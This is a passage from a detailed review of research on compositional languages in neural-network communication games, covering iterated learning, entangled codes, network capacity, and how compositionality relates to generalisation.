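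LSTM receivers did about equally well on the two codes, both in learning speed and on new points. Yet a 45-degree rotation is the same operation as the entangled code, a difference and a sum, except for scaling and the absence of wrapping. Their explanation is that the last layer of a typical network is linear, so it can learn any rotation of the outputs as easily as the outputs themselves.

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) offer a theory that helps explain why the two experiments differ. They study kernel models, which approximate very wide neural networks and are simple enough to analyse exactly. For an input with two parts, they prove that the model's answer to a new combination is always the sum of a value for each part. The model can fit any training data because it can add a correction for each pair it was trained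 on, but it has no such correction for a new pair.

A receiver can recover rotated coordinates this way, because each original coordinate is the sum of one value for each symbol. It can't decode every message in the modular code this way. Suppose the receiver scores each of the 31 possible answers by adding one number per symbol. When a given first symbol is paired with each of the 31 second symbols, each answer is correct exactly once, and the same is true when a given second symbol is paired with each first symbol. Averaged over all 961 messages, the correct answer's score must therefore equal the average score of all the answers, so it can't be the highest every time. Such a receiver can memorise the training messages, but it can't decode all the others correctly.

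The theory fits what these receivers did, even though an LSTM isn't a kernel model and could learn modular arithmetic properly. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the theory also described several deep image networks well. They warn that a compositional code may not be enough, because even on tasks that can be solved with a sum, a model may carry over part of what it memorised or rely on accidental correlations in its training data.

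### Numbers as bags of objects

*The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019) reports a case in which iterated learning failed to produce a compositional code. A sender describes a collection of up to five As and up to five Bs, using at most two symbols from a vocabulary of ten. The receiver has to pick the right collection from 15 candidates. A compositional language would use one symbol for the number of As and the other for the number of Bs.

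They presented the same numbers to the networks in three formats:

- **Concatenation.** Two blocks of slots, one for As and one for Bs, with a single active slot in each block to mark the count.
- **Image.** A picture of the objects.
- **Bag.** An unordered collection with one item per object, so that two As and three Bs arrive as five separate items. The network has to do the counting itself.

With concatenated inputs and images, topographic similarity rose over the generations. With bags it didn't, and no compositional language developed. To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained new networks on fixed languages. The compositional language took the fewest training steps in almost every case. With bags, new senders still learned it fastest, but new receivers learned an emergent language faster.

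They conclude from this that iterated learning leads to compositional languages only if receivers need fewer steps to learn them. The evidence is one chain for each of the three formats, because training was slow, though they say that results varied little in their exploratory runs. The learning-speed curves are better supported, with ten runs each. The chains had no data bottleneck, since each new sender trained on 2,000 samples covering at most 36 inputs. This doesn't explain the failure with bags, because the other two chains became more compositional under the same conditions.

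A thesis on the same kind of game, *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*, suggests what receivers found easier about the emergent languages. It computes topographic similarity in two ways. The first is the usual count of how many of the two numbers differ. The second uses numerical distance, so four As are closer to five As than to one A.

| Language | Topographic similarity, same or different | Topographic similarity, numerical distance |
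|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Emergent, reconstruction game | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Emergent, picking game | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Random holistic | −0.04 | 0.01 |

The compositional language works like English number words, in which "four" is no more similar to "five" than to "nine". The emergent languages tend to give similar quantities similar messages. In one of them, the messages for one to five Bs with no As were ttxt, tttx, tttv, ttht and tthh. This language has little structure by the usual measure, but more than the compositional language when structure is measured by numerical distance.

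In the reconstruction game, iterated learning raised the numerical version of the score by about 0.1 compared with ordinary training, so transmission made these languages more regular in a way that suited networks that have to count. When the inputs were concatenated counts instead, new senders and receivers learned more compositional hand-made languages faster, and iterated learning produced an almost perfectly compositional language.

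### The size and design of the learner

A compositional code takes less memory to store than a holistic one but can take more bits to send. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* with five shapes and five colours. A holistic code can number the 25 combinations with 5 bits, but the network has to store 25 entries. A compositional code needs 6 bits, 3 for the shape and 3 for the colour, but the network has to store only 10 entries.

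One study tested the prediction that networks with too few parameters would fail, networks with too many would memorise the training data, and networks in between would develop compositional codes. Its inputs had six attributes with ten values each, or a million combinations. Numbering every combination takes 20 bits, while a compositional code takes 24, four for each attribute. The study varied message length from 19 to 25 bits and network size from about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters.

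The smallest networks succeeded only when messages were long enough for a compositional code, while larger ones could succeed with messages too short for a fully compositional code. This supports the prediction that compositional codes need less capacity. The experiments did not find the predicted upper limit on capacity, above which networks would memorise instead. One network with 971,400 parameters got every training input right and every validation input wrong, but such memorising was rare, and Resnick and colleagues leave the absence of an upper limit as an open question.

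If compositional codes save capacity, small learners should benefit from them most. In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues found a weaker correlation between compositionality and learning speed in a GRU with 50 units than in one with 500, which doesn't obviously fit that expectation. However, this result is only loosely comparable with the capacity experiment, which trained senders and receivers together and so concerns which codes a pair can develop. A correlation also doesn't measure how much time a learner saves.

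The design of the network seems to matter more than its size. Perkins (2021), in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, started with a compositional language for objects with five attributes of ten values each. Every attribute value had its own four-symbol word, and a message was five words in a row. Perkins then disguised the language in several ways, including these:

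- **Reordering** moves the 20 message positions around in the same way for every message. The result is still compositional, because each position still belongs to one attribute.
- **Projection** multiplies the whole message by a fixed random matrix and converts the result back into symbols.
- **Running sum** replaces each symbol with the total of all symbols so far, modulo the size of the vocabulary. With four symbols, 1 3 2 0 becomes 1 0 2 2. Changing the first symbol from 1 to 2 gives 2 1 3 3, so one change affects every position.

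The usual compositionality measures give low scores to the projected and running-sum languages. The next table shows how long networks took to learn to produce each language, relative to the original compositional one. Training stopped at 20 times the original language's learning time.

| Learner | Reordering | Projection | Running sum | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, two layers | 1 | 2.1 | over 20 | over 20 |
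| LSTM, one layer | 1 | 2.2 | 7 | over 20 |
| LSTM, two layers | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.6 | over 20 |
| Transformer, one layer | 1.02 | 2.5 | 10 | over 20 |
| Hash table | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.06 |

The hash table, a program that stores each input with its message, took about as long to learn a random language as a compositional one. A compositional language has recurring parts, but the repetition helps only a learner that uses what it learned from one message to learn others.

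Which language a network learns better depends on its architecture. Recurrent networks process symbols one at a time while updating a memory, which suits a running sum. Perkins also trained receivers on each language for as long as they needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy on the original language. A two-layer GRU then had 94 per cent accuracy on the running-sum language and 57 per cent on the projected one, while a feed-forward network had 44 per cent on the running sum and 77 per cent on the projection.

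Making the networks larger changed little for most of the languages, but for the running sum a much larger LSTM cut the relative learning time from 7 to 2.7.

Networks still took longer to learn every disguised language that was no longer compositional than the original, usually about twice as long or more. Perkins shows that non-compositional languages vary enormously, and that the random ones, which researchers often use for comparison, are an extreme case.

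The claim about people in the paper's title is weaker. Online workers learned codes for coloured shapes and then had to name combinations they had not seen. They did well on the plain compositional code only when it used English abbreviations such as "redcir". Someone who recognises "red" and "cir" hardly needs to discover structure, and most of the disguised versions of the code also hide the abbreviations. With unfamiliar words, people did poorly on every code, including the compositional one.

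### Compositional with respect to what

All the usual measures of compositionality start from a list of attributes chosen by the researcher. Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, point out that a code can be compositional for one list and not for another. In the holistic language from the miniature world, for example, the second letter is *a* for boxes and *b* for circles, while the first letter is *b* for the blue box and the red circle and *a* for the other two objects. Suppose we call the blue box and the red circle "zim" and the other two "zam". With shape and zim-or-zam as the attributes, the code is perfectly compositional.

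Every unambiguous code in that world is likewise compositional for some pair of attributes. The four objects divide into two pairs in three ways: by colour, by shape, or into zims and zams. Each letter of an unambiguous code makes one of these divisions, and the two letters have to make different ones. That gives three possible pairs of attributes with eight codes each, which accounts for all 24. The 16 holistic codes are the ones whose pair of attributes includes zim-or-zam.

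Kuciński and colleagues conclude that if all combinations of features are equally common, a learner can't tell from the data alone which attributes are the intended ones, because shuffling which object has which features leaves the data looking exactly the same. Anything that favours a compositional code must therefore come from assumptions built into the data or the training.

They also show how training can supply such an assumption. Suppose noise sometimes replaces a symbol on its way to the receiver, and the penalty grows with the number of features the receiver gets wrong. They prove that, up to a certain noise level, the best one-to-one codes are exactly the compositional ones.

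In the four-object world, suppose each letter flips with probability ε. In the compositional language, each flip makes one feature wrong, so the expected number of errors is 2ε. In the holistic language, flipping only the second letter of ba gives bb, which turns a blue box into a red circle and makes both features wrong. The expected number of errors is 3ε − 2ε². When ε is 0.1, the compositional language averages 0.2 errors and the holistic one 0.28, and the compositional language has fewer expected errors for any ε between zero and one half. But this penalty counts errors in colour and shape. If it counted errors in shape and zim-or-zam, the holistic language would have fewer expected errors, by the same margin.

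#### Whether the choice of attributes is arbitrary

Compositional codes have a real advantage in games about colour and shape, but part of it comes from how the researchers divided up meaning before training. A receiver that has to output attributes one by one learns fastest from a code that sends them one by one, and the receivers in the 2020 study had a separate output for each attribute. One could reply that colour and shape matter to people, whereas Kharitonov and Baroni's difference-and-sum task is contrived, since few people need to know a sum modulo 31. But the numbers of As and Bs are sensible attributes too, and when those counts didn't arrive already separated, receivers learned a different kind of code faster.

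A division of meanings can also be worth having because it is useful for many tasks. A receiver that needs only one attribute can read it from one symbol of a compositional code, while the entangled code requires both symbols and some arithmetic. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) tests such reuse with balls that differ in elasticity and friction. The researchers froze a compositional sender that had trained on questions such as which of two balls is more elastic. They then trained new receivers on its messages to answer a question the sender had never trained on, whether one ball's elasticity is greater than another's friction. The receivers answered 89.8 per cent of held-out cases correctly. But the old and new questions concern the same two properties. The experiment therefore supports compositional codes for tasks that share a division of meanings,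 and does not show what happens when a new task needs a different division.

The statistics of the inputs may favour some ways of dividing up meanings over others. In a typical game they favour none, because every combination of attributes is equally common. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) notes that real features tend to occur together, since only some things are likely to be hairy or have wagging tails. It leaves open whether iterated learning would favour languages whose structure reflects such patterns.

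Elmoznino and colleagues try to avoid choosing the attributes themselves. In their main definition, the parts are whatever symbols give the shortest overall description of a network's internal representation. This helps, but the parts then depend on the representation, which will compress best in terms of whatever it keeps separate, whether that is colour and shape or zims and zams.

### Whether compositional codes are still simpler

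Compositional codes are simpler only in comparison with a typical arbitrary code, and only for a learner whose inputs and answers already divide meanings the way the code does.

For two attributes of 31 values, it takes about 226 bits to specify a compositional code and about 8,140 to specify an arbitrary one-to-one code. An entangled code is almost as short as a compositional one, because it only adds a line of arithmetic that applies the difference-and-sum rule. Receivers that had to recover the attributes nevertheless took four times as long to learn the entangled code. Most programming languages provide modular addition as a single instruction, but a newly initialised LSTM doesn't, so description length in the abstract doesn't predict how quickly a particular network will learn a code.

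Even the length of a description depends on the vocabulary available. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* writes out two codes for four objects (a blue circle, a red circle, a blue box and a red box) as small grammars. The compositional grammar takes 43 characters and the holistic one 56, because the holistic one has to list every object separately. Both grammars use the words "blue", "red", "circle" and "box". If the colour words were replaced by "zim" and "zam", each meaning a circle of one colour or a box of the other, a holistic code could have the shorter grammar, and the compositional one would have to list every object.

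## Whether languages that generalise must be compositional

The three views of why learners do better with compositional languages lead to different predictions about new combinations of attribute values. If the benefit comes from recurring parts, a receiver learning a language without them should acquire little more than a lookup table, which fails on anything new. If the benefit depends on the task and the learner, a non-compositional language should work just as well for a receiver that has adapted to it. If the benefit arises when one learner passes the language to the next, there is no reason to expect compositionality to matter to a pair that never teaches anyone. The other half of Chaabouni and colleagues' 2020 paper is directly relevant because it examines how well the original pairs generalise.

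### Variety in the inputs

Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs on input spaces of 25 to 10,000 inputs. They held out a tenth of each space and analysed only the pairs that got more than 99.9 per cent of the training inputs right. Accuracy on the held-out inputs rose with the size of the space (rank correlation 0.86). The way the space was divided into attributes and values made no significant difference. For example, pairs did about equally well with two attributes of 100 values and four attributes of 10 values, both of which give 10,000 inputs.

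In a small input space, with two attributes of 10 values, the pairs got none of the held-out inputs right, and smaller networks, which had less room to memorise, did no better. With two attributes of 100 values, even two-layer networks generalised, although they had more room to memorise. Chaabouni and colleagues warn that many reports of neural networks failing to generalise come from very small input spaces, where ad hoc solutions can be enough.

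A larger space also provides more training inputs, so they ran another experiment that kept that number fixed. They sampled 10,000 inputs from each of three spaces of different sizes, trained on 9,000 and tested on the rest. Density is the share of the space that the sample covers.

| Values per attribute | Possible inputs | Density | Average number of partners per value in training | Accuracy on held-out inputs |
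|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 19,600 | 0.51 | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 0.25 | 45 | 22.8% |

At the lowest density, a learner sees each value with half as many values of the other attribute, so it has less evidence that the two attributes vary independently. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the variety of training inputs matters as well as their number.

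Some of the drop may come from the message format, though, which was three symbols from a vocabulary of 100 in all three versions. One symbol can name any of 100 values but not any of 140 or 200, so in the two larger spaces a code with separate positions for each attribute would need four symbols. With only three, the coding problem is harder. Chaabouni and colleagues also found that pairs generalise well only if there are many more possible messages than inputs, and the number of possible messages per input fell from 100 to 25 across the three spaces.

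Experiments with other kinds of network also suggest that variety in the training data helps generalisation. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures that combined features such as a colour and a shape. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not help the classifiers with new combinations, but adding more values of each feature, such as more colours, and more combinations did. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also found that image generators did better after seeing many combinations a few times each than a few combinations many times. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) report that transformers are better at extending sentence structures to new positions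 when the training data has more ways of building each type of phrase.

### A weak link with compositionality

Chaabouni and colleagues then asked whether the pairs that generalised better had more compositional languages. They tested this separately in 141 settings, each with its own input space and message format. At least one of the three compositionality measures correlated significantly with accuracy on held-out inputs in only 4 settings.

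Most of these tests had little statistical power. Each setting had about ten runs, so a rank correlation had to reach roughly 0.79 to be significant at the 1 per cent level. The 141 settings together provide stronger evidence. If the true correlation were 0.5 in every setting and every run had succeeded, about eleven settings should have reached significance for each measure. Chaabouni and colleagues found three for topographic similarity, three for positional disentanglement and one for bag-of-symbols disentanglement. These results rule out a strong correlation across all settings, but a correlation of about 0.3 could easily have gone undetected.

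In the main format, pairs with more than 98 per cent accuracy on held-out inputs had languages whose positional disentanglement, a measure of compositionality, ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cites two earlier papers that also reported generalisation without compositionality.

Compositionality was therefore not necessary, but Chaabouni and colleagues argue that the strictest kind, positional disentanglement, was close to sufficient. In the main format, no highly compositional language had low accuracy. Across all settings, 90 per cent of the languages that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement had more than 80 per cent accuracy on held-out inputs. The share was 50 per cent for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11 per cent for topographic similarity.

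These shares mix settings of very different sizes, and size alone strongly predicts generalisation. Small input spaces allow formats with few possible messages, and topographic similarity tends to be higher in those formats. Many of the languages with topographic similarity above 0.5 may therefore come from spaces where no pair generalised, whatever its language, which could account for much of the 0.11. The 0.90 is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all languages generalised.

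A perfect compositionality score does not guarantee that a language will generalise unless the language suits the task, as the compositional code's failure on the difference-and-sum task showed. Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers might drop compositionality as a goal and aim directly for languages that agents learn quickly, pass on easily and generalise from.

### Two languages taken apart

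To see how a language can generalise without being fully compositional, Chaabouni and colleagues analysed two languages from the main format. Both pairs of agents got more than 99 per cent of held-out inputs right, but one language scored 0.70 on positional disentanglement and the other 0.05. The next table shows how much each position reveals about each of the two attributes, labelled A and B, as a percentage of the information needed to identify one value out of 100.

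| Position | Partly entangled language: A | Partly entangled language: B | Highly entangled language: A | Highly entangled language: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 44 | 37 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 | 90 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 96 | 3 | 47 | 38 |

In the partly entangled language, position 2 stands almost entirely for B and position 3 for A. Two symbols would be enough for a fully compositional code, so position 1 could be redundant or noise. The researchers tested this by corrupting the messages and giving them to the original receiver. Shuffling a position gives each message the symbol that some other message has there. The table gives the percentage of attribute values the receiver still got right.

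| Change to the messages | Partly entangled: A | B | Both | Highly entangled: A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle position 1 | 89 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 6 |
| Shuffle position 2 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 8 |
| Shuffle position 3 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 3 |
| Shuffle positions 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Shuffle positions 1 and 3 | 1 | 68 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shuffle positions 1 and 2 | 89 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
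| Reorder the symbols within each message | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

With only position 3 intact, the receiver of the partly entangled language identified A 89 per cent of the time, and with only position 2 intact it identified B 68 per cent of the time. Position 1 was useless by itself, but the receiver needed it to get every input right. With positions 1 and 3 intact, the receiver always identified A, and with positions 1 and 2 intact it always identified B.

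Position 1 settles ambiguities in positions 2 and 3. The sender doesn't use all 100 symbols in those positions, so some symbols have to stand for more than one value. Chaabouni and colleagues measured how reliably each symbol indicates a single value. Position 1 was significantly more informative about B in messages where position 2 was less reliable than average, and more informative about A in messages where position 3 was less reliable than average. They compare this to natural languages, where the rest of a phrase usually clears up an ambiguous word, as "river" does for "bank".

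In the highly entangled language, by contrast, every position carries a bit under half of the information about each attribute. If any one position is shuffled, the receiver gets both attributes right at most 8 per cent of the time. Reordering the symbols also ruins the messages, so position matters, but the researchers could not work out how. A person who knew that one symbol was corrupt could still recover one attribute from most messages in the partly entangled language, but very little from the highly entangled one. The two pairs did equally well on new inputs when the messages were intact.

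### How a tangled code can generalise

The highly entangled language can't be an arbitrary lookup table, because the sender produced messages for 1,000 inputs it had never seen and the receiver decoded nearly all of them. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a doctoral thesis, treats this kind of success as the sign that a language is compositional, because arbitrary forms offer no reliable way to handle new meanings. By that definition, any language that generalises is compositional. The narrower definition used here excludes the highly entangled language, so its success needs another explanation.

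A likely explanation is that the networks process the attributes separately even though the messages don't encode them separately. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that the principle of compositionality is about languages and doesn't specify what it means for a network to be compositional. In the 2020 game, the sender's input lists the two attributes side by side, and one layer of weights converts it into the sender's starting memory. That memory is therefore the sum of one vector for the A value and one for the B value. Training adjusts each vector in combination with about 90 values of the other attribute, so a new combination starts from two vectors that have already been trained. The receiver also predicts each attribute separately, though the attributes can get mixed together between these two stages.

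This is an inference from the design, since the shuffling tests don't show what happens inside the networks. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the pairs that failed with 100 inputs had the same design. The later layers must also learn to treat each half the same way whatever accompanies it, and more varied training inputs may help them do so. Uselis and colleagues found that image classifiers represented combinations as sums of their parts only after training on many different combinations. They also proved that, once a network does this, two combinations for each value are enough to handle all the others.

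If this is right, generalisation depends on reusing what the networks learned about each value, as the recurring-parts view holds, but contrary to that view, the reusable parts don't have to be visible in the message.

### A harder test

In most of these experiments, the held-out inputs were a random tenth of the space, so every value had appeared with dozens of other values in training. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, argue that such a test is too easy to show the benefit of compositionality. They kept the main format but made one value, 0, rare. The only training inputs that contained it were (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). They tested the agents on the other 196 inputs that contain 0, as well as on ordinary held-out inputs.

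They compared Chaabouni and colleagues' networks with ones that use a modified attention mechanism, which had helped with a similar problem. They ran each version 20 times.

| Networks | Ordinary held-out inputs | Held-out inputs with the rare value | Positional disentanglement | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| With modified attention | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

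The standard pairs never handled the rare value, but the modified pairs did in some runs. No run with a low score on positional disentanglement or topographic similarity succeeded, and many runs with high scores failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient, the opposite of what Chaabouni and colleagues concluded.

There is good evidence that a compositional language isn't sufficient for generalisation, because the receiver must also learn to use the language's regularity. In a separate experiment, receivers were trained alone on a hand-written compositional language with the same rare value. The standard receiver got only 44 per cent of the rare-value inputs right on average, with large differences between runs, while the modified receiver got them all. A smaller standard receiver, with 100 units instead of 500, got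 81 per cent right.

The evidence that compositionality is necessary for generalisation is weaker. All the successes came from the modified networks, which also produced more compositional languages, so the architecture could be responsible for both the success and the compositionality. Auersperger and Pecina also calculated the compositionality scores on the rare-value inputs. A sender that gives those inputs erratic messages will get a low score and leave the receiver unable to decode them, so part of the link between compositionality and generalisation is probably automatic.

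A pair that couldn't handle 0 in a given position usually replaced it with the same wrong value, whatever the other attribute was. This is why the accuracies clustered near 0, just under a half, and near 1, depending on whether a pair had learned 0 in neither position, one, or both. The pairs were treating 0 as a unit but confusing it with another value. The test may therefore measure how well a network learns a new word from two or three examples as much as how well it combines words it knows. Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge this objection and reply that people can learn from so little data.

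### Original and new receivers

Compositionality was almost unrelated to how well the original pairs generalised, yet in the main format it correlated at about 0.8 with how well new receivers of the original design did on held-out inputs. The senders, languages and type of network were the same, but the new receivers had acquired the language in a different way.

Chaabouni and colleagues don't explain the difference in detail, but it may arise because the original pair adapted to each other. When the original receiver misread a message, the sender received less reward and tried something else, so over many rounds the language could drift towards messages that receiver could decode easily. A frozen sender can't adapt to a new receiver in this way. The new receiver can fit the training messages of a less compositional language in many ways that fail on new messages, whereas the easiest way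 to fit a more compositional language is more likely to work on new messages too.

The original receiver also trained while the language was still changing, so it practised on many messages besides the final versions that a new receiver sees. This might make it more tolerant of unfamiliar messages. Both ideas are inferences that the 2020 experiments did not test. One test would be to start a new receiver from the original receiver's initial weights. If it then did well with a tangled language, that would suggest the language had grown to suit those weights.

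Joint training can also make a pair generalise worse, because the receiver may overfit to the training inputs. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, therefore measure generalisation with a newly trained receiver. Whether joint training helps or harms, the original pair's accuracy depends on the networks' shared history as well as on their language.

Another possible explanation is that the original pairs' scores varied too little to show a correlation. Pairs in this format averaged about 93 per cent on held-out inputs, and many were above 98. With 1,000 test inputs, the difference between 99.0 and 99.4 per cent is four inputs, which is mostly noise. *Information Structure in Mappings* reports that more regular languages generalised better early in training but that the link faded as accuracy approached its ceiling, which fits this explanation. Applying it to the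 2020 runs is also an inference.

Rita and colleagues suggest that standard training produces languages too similar in compositionality for a correlation with generalisation to show up. In the 2020 main format, though, compositionality varied enough to predict how well new receivers would generalise. So if a narrow range of scores hid the link for the original pairs, it was probably the range of their accuracy.

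### Why Ren and colleagues found a strong link

Ren and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.928 between topographic similarity and success on held-out objects, which seems to contradict the 2020 null result. They held out 8 of their 64 objects and ran neural iterated learning many times, choosing at random how long each generation's new networks trained. New senders trained for 60 to 4,000 rounds, and new receivers for 5 to 200 batches.

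Their runs therefore differed in how they were trained, whereas the runs that Chaabouni and colleagues compared within a setting differed only by chance. The shortest training times were too short for a language to be passed on, so they led to little structure and poor results on new objects. Part of the correlation reflects the difference between good and bad training times, so the correlation can't show how much the structure itself contributed to those results.

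The pairs also had different histories, because Ren and colleagues' networks were new learners in every generation. This makes Ren and colleagues' results more comparable to Chaabouni and colleagues' test of new receivers, where the correlation was also strong, than to the test of original pairs.

The size of the space may also matter. Ren and colleagues used 64 objects, fewer than the 100 inputs at which Chaabouni and colleagues' pairs got nothing right, and their own pairs without resets also did badly on held-out objects. A space this small may have too little variety for networks to learn to treat the attributes separately, so a pair may need a regular language to generalise. A space of 10,000 seems to have enough variety for pairs to generalise without one. The two games also differ, since Ren and colleagues' receivers picked an object from a set of candidates.

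*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) found a much weaker correlation in an even smaller space. Senders described balls with five levels of elasticity and five of friction, and receivers had to say which of two balls had more of each. Five of the 25 combinations were held out of training, and the receivers were replaced at intervals. Across 80 runs that differed only in their random seed, positional disentanglement correlated at 0.43 with accuracy on the held-out combinations. The 43 runs with more compositional languages averaged 79.3 per cent on those combinations, and the other 37 averaged 75.9.

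In a control version, each message was a single symbol from a vocabulary of 25, so it had no parts to recombine. Sender and receiver pairs still got both comparisons right in 71.2 per cent of held-out cases, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Elasticity and friction come in degrees, so a sender can probably give an unfamiliar ball the symbol of a similar one, and the receiver's comparison will often still be correct.

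## Whether overfitting and narrow measures hid the link to generalisation

Compositionality hardly predicted how well the original sender-receiver pairs generalised. Several researchers blame the pairs' joint training, the measures of compositionality, or the choice of test inputs. If one of these is at fault, correcting it should reveal a link between compositionality and generalisation.

### The two parts of the loss

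Rita and colleagues start with the mathematics of the reconstruction game. The sender sends message m for input x with probability π(m | x). Given m, the receiver assigns each input x a probability ρ(x | m). Training minimises the average of −log ρ(x | m) for the right input x, which is 0 if the receiver always gives that input probability 1 and grows as that probability falls.

For any fixed sender there is a best possible receiver, which knows exactly how the sender behaves and applies Bayes' rule to each message:

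$$\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\,\pi(m \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\pi(m \mid x')}$$

Here p(x) is how often input x occurs. A real receiver falls short of this one. Its log-probability for the right input equals the best receiver's log-probability minus a shortfall, log(ρ*/ρ), so the average loss splits into two averages:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\, D_{KL}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

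The information term measures how uncertain the best possible receiver would be about the input after reading the message. It does not depend on the actual receiver, and it is 0 when each message is used for only one input. The co-adaptation term measures how far the actual receiver's probabilities are from the best receiver's, averaged over messages, and it is 0 when the two match.

In the four-object world, suppose the sender uses the colour-only language, with aa for blue and bb for red. The best receiver can only split its guess equally between a box and a circle, so the information term is 1 bit. If the actual receiver has learned to give boxes 90 per cent probability, the total loss is 1.74 bits, and the extra 0.74 is co-adaptation.

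The information term is 0 for all 24 unambiguous languages, so only the co-adaptation term can favour compositional languages over holistic ones. Suppose that, partway through training, a receiver would give the right object a probability of 80 per cent if the language were compositional but only 50 per cent if it were holistic. The loss would be 0.32 bits for the compositional language and 1 bit for the holistic one, all of it co-adaptation. A sender whose receiver is still learning therefore does better with messages that the receiver can already work out. But once the receiver has memorised every training message, the co-adaptation term is 0 for any unambiguous code and no longer favours compositional languages.

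These two terms resemble the pressures from communication and learning in Kirby and colleagues' account of human language. Even a pair that never teaches its language to anyone else faces some pressure from learning, because its own receiver has to learn the language. Rita and colleagues prove that the same split holds for the picking game and for other common rewards, as long as both networks are trained on the same reward.

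Each term can also overfit. In information overfitting, the sender gives every training input its own message but sends ambiguous messages for other inputs. In co-adaptation overfitting, the sender and receiver agree on what the training messages mean, but the agreement does not carry over to new messages.

### The probe receiver

Calculating the best receiver exactly would mean summing over every possible input, so Rita and colleagues train one instead. They freeze the sender and receiver, then train a new receiver from random weights on the sender's messages until it stops improving. The loss of this probe receiver estimates the information term. The original receiver's loss minus the probe's estimates the co-adaptation term.

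They estimate the terms outside the training set by training the probe on inputs from the whole space and measuring its loss on the test inputs. A probe trained only on the test inputs would memorise them.

Their game is much sparser than the 2020 one. Objects have six attributes with ten values each, giving a million possible objects, and the pairs train on 4,000 of them (0.4 per cent). Messages have up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten.

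With ordinary joint training, the information loss soon fell to almost 0 on both training and test inputs. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training inputs but rose on the test inputs. The senders were therefore giving distinct messages even to unseen objects, but the receivers they had trained with couldn't decode them.

To check whether the co-adaptation term affects the language at all, they also varied its weight in the sender's training. With no weight on it, the sender learned only from the information term, while the receiver still learned as usual. Raising the weight from zero to its normal level improved generalisation by 15 percentage points. This is the study's most direct evidence that a receiver's difficulties push the sender towards a better code, even though the receiver overfits.

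### Limiting the receiver's training

If a receiver that has memorised the training messages puts no useful pressure on the sender, limiting the receiver's training should help. Rita and colleagues compared three procedures. In the usual one, the receiver trains continuously alongside the sender. In the other two, a new receiver replaces the old one after every update to the sender, and trains either for a fixed number of steps or until its results on a separate validation set stop improving. Replacing the receiver this often takes the resetting in Li and Bowling's experiment to an extreme.

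They also tried ways to limit overfitting in a continuously trained receiver that take less computation. These included weight decay, which penalises large weights, and removing layer normalisation, which rescales values inside the network.

| Receiver's training | Generalisation | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuous, with weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
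| Continuous, with weight decay and no layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| New receiver each time, stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| New receiver each time, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

Applying weight decay to the sender instead raised generalisation only to 0.62 and left topographic similarity at 0.22, so the overfitting seems to occur mainly in the receiver.

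Performance depended heavily on the fixed number of steps. Below about 50 steps, the receivers had learned too little and the pairs did badly on both training and test inputs. Between 50 and 250, the pairs did well on both. Beyond 250, training accuracy was at its maximum but test accuracy fell sharply. Topographic similarity also rose and then fell as the number of steps increased, much as it did when Ren and colleagues varied how long new senders trained.

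Across these runs, topographic similarity and generalisation correlated strongly. Pairs with continuously trained receivers were all close together at the overfitted end of the range. Rita and colleagues suggest that this narrow spread hid the correlation in earlier studies, which used continuous training.

#### How far this explains the 2020 result

The correlation comes from changing how long the receivers train, which changes both the language and the pair's success, so it does not show how much of the gain the structure itself produced. Weight decay raised generalisation from 0.58 to 0.72, while topographic similarity rose only from 0.22 to 0.25, a change no larger than the spread between runs. From the third row of the table to the last, generalisation rose by only 0.08 while topographic similarity rose by 0.12.

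The two studies also tested different receivers. Chaabouni and colleagues tested the original one, while Rita and colleagues tested a new one. Rita and colleagues therefore measured how well new learners did. Chaabouni and colleagues had already found in 2020 that this was strongly linked to compositionality under ordinary continuous training.

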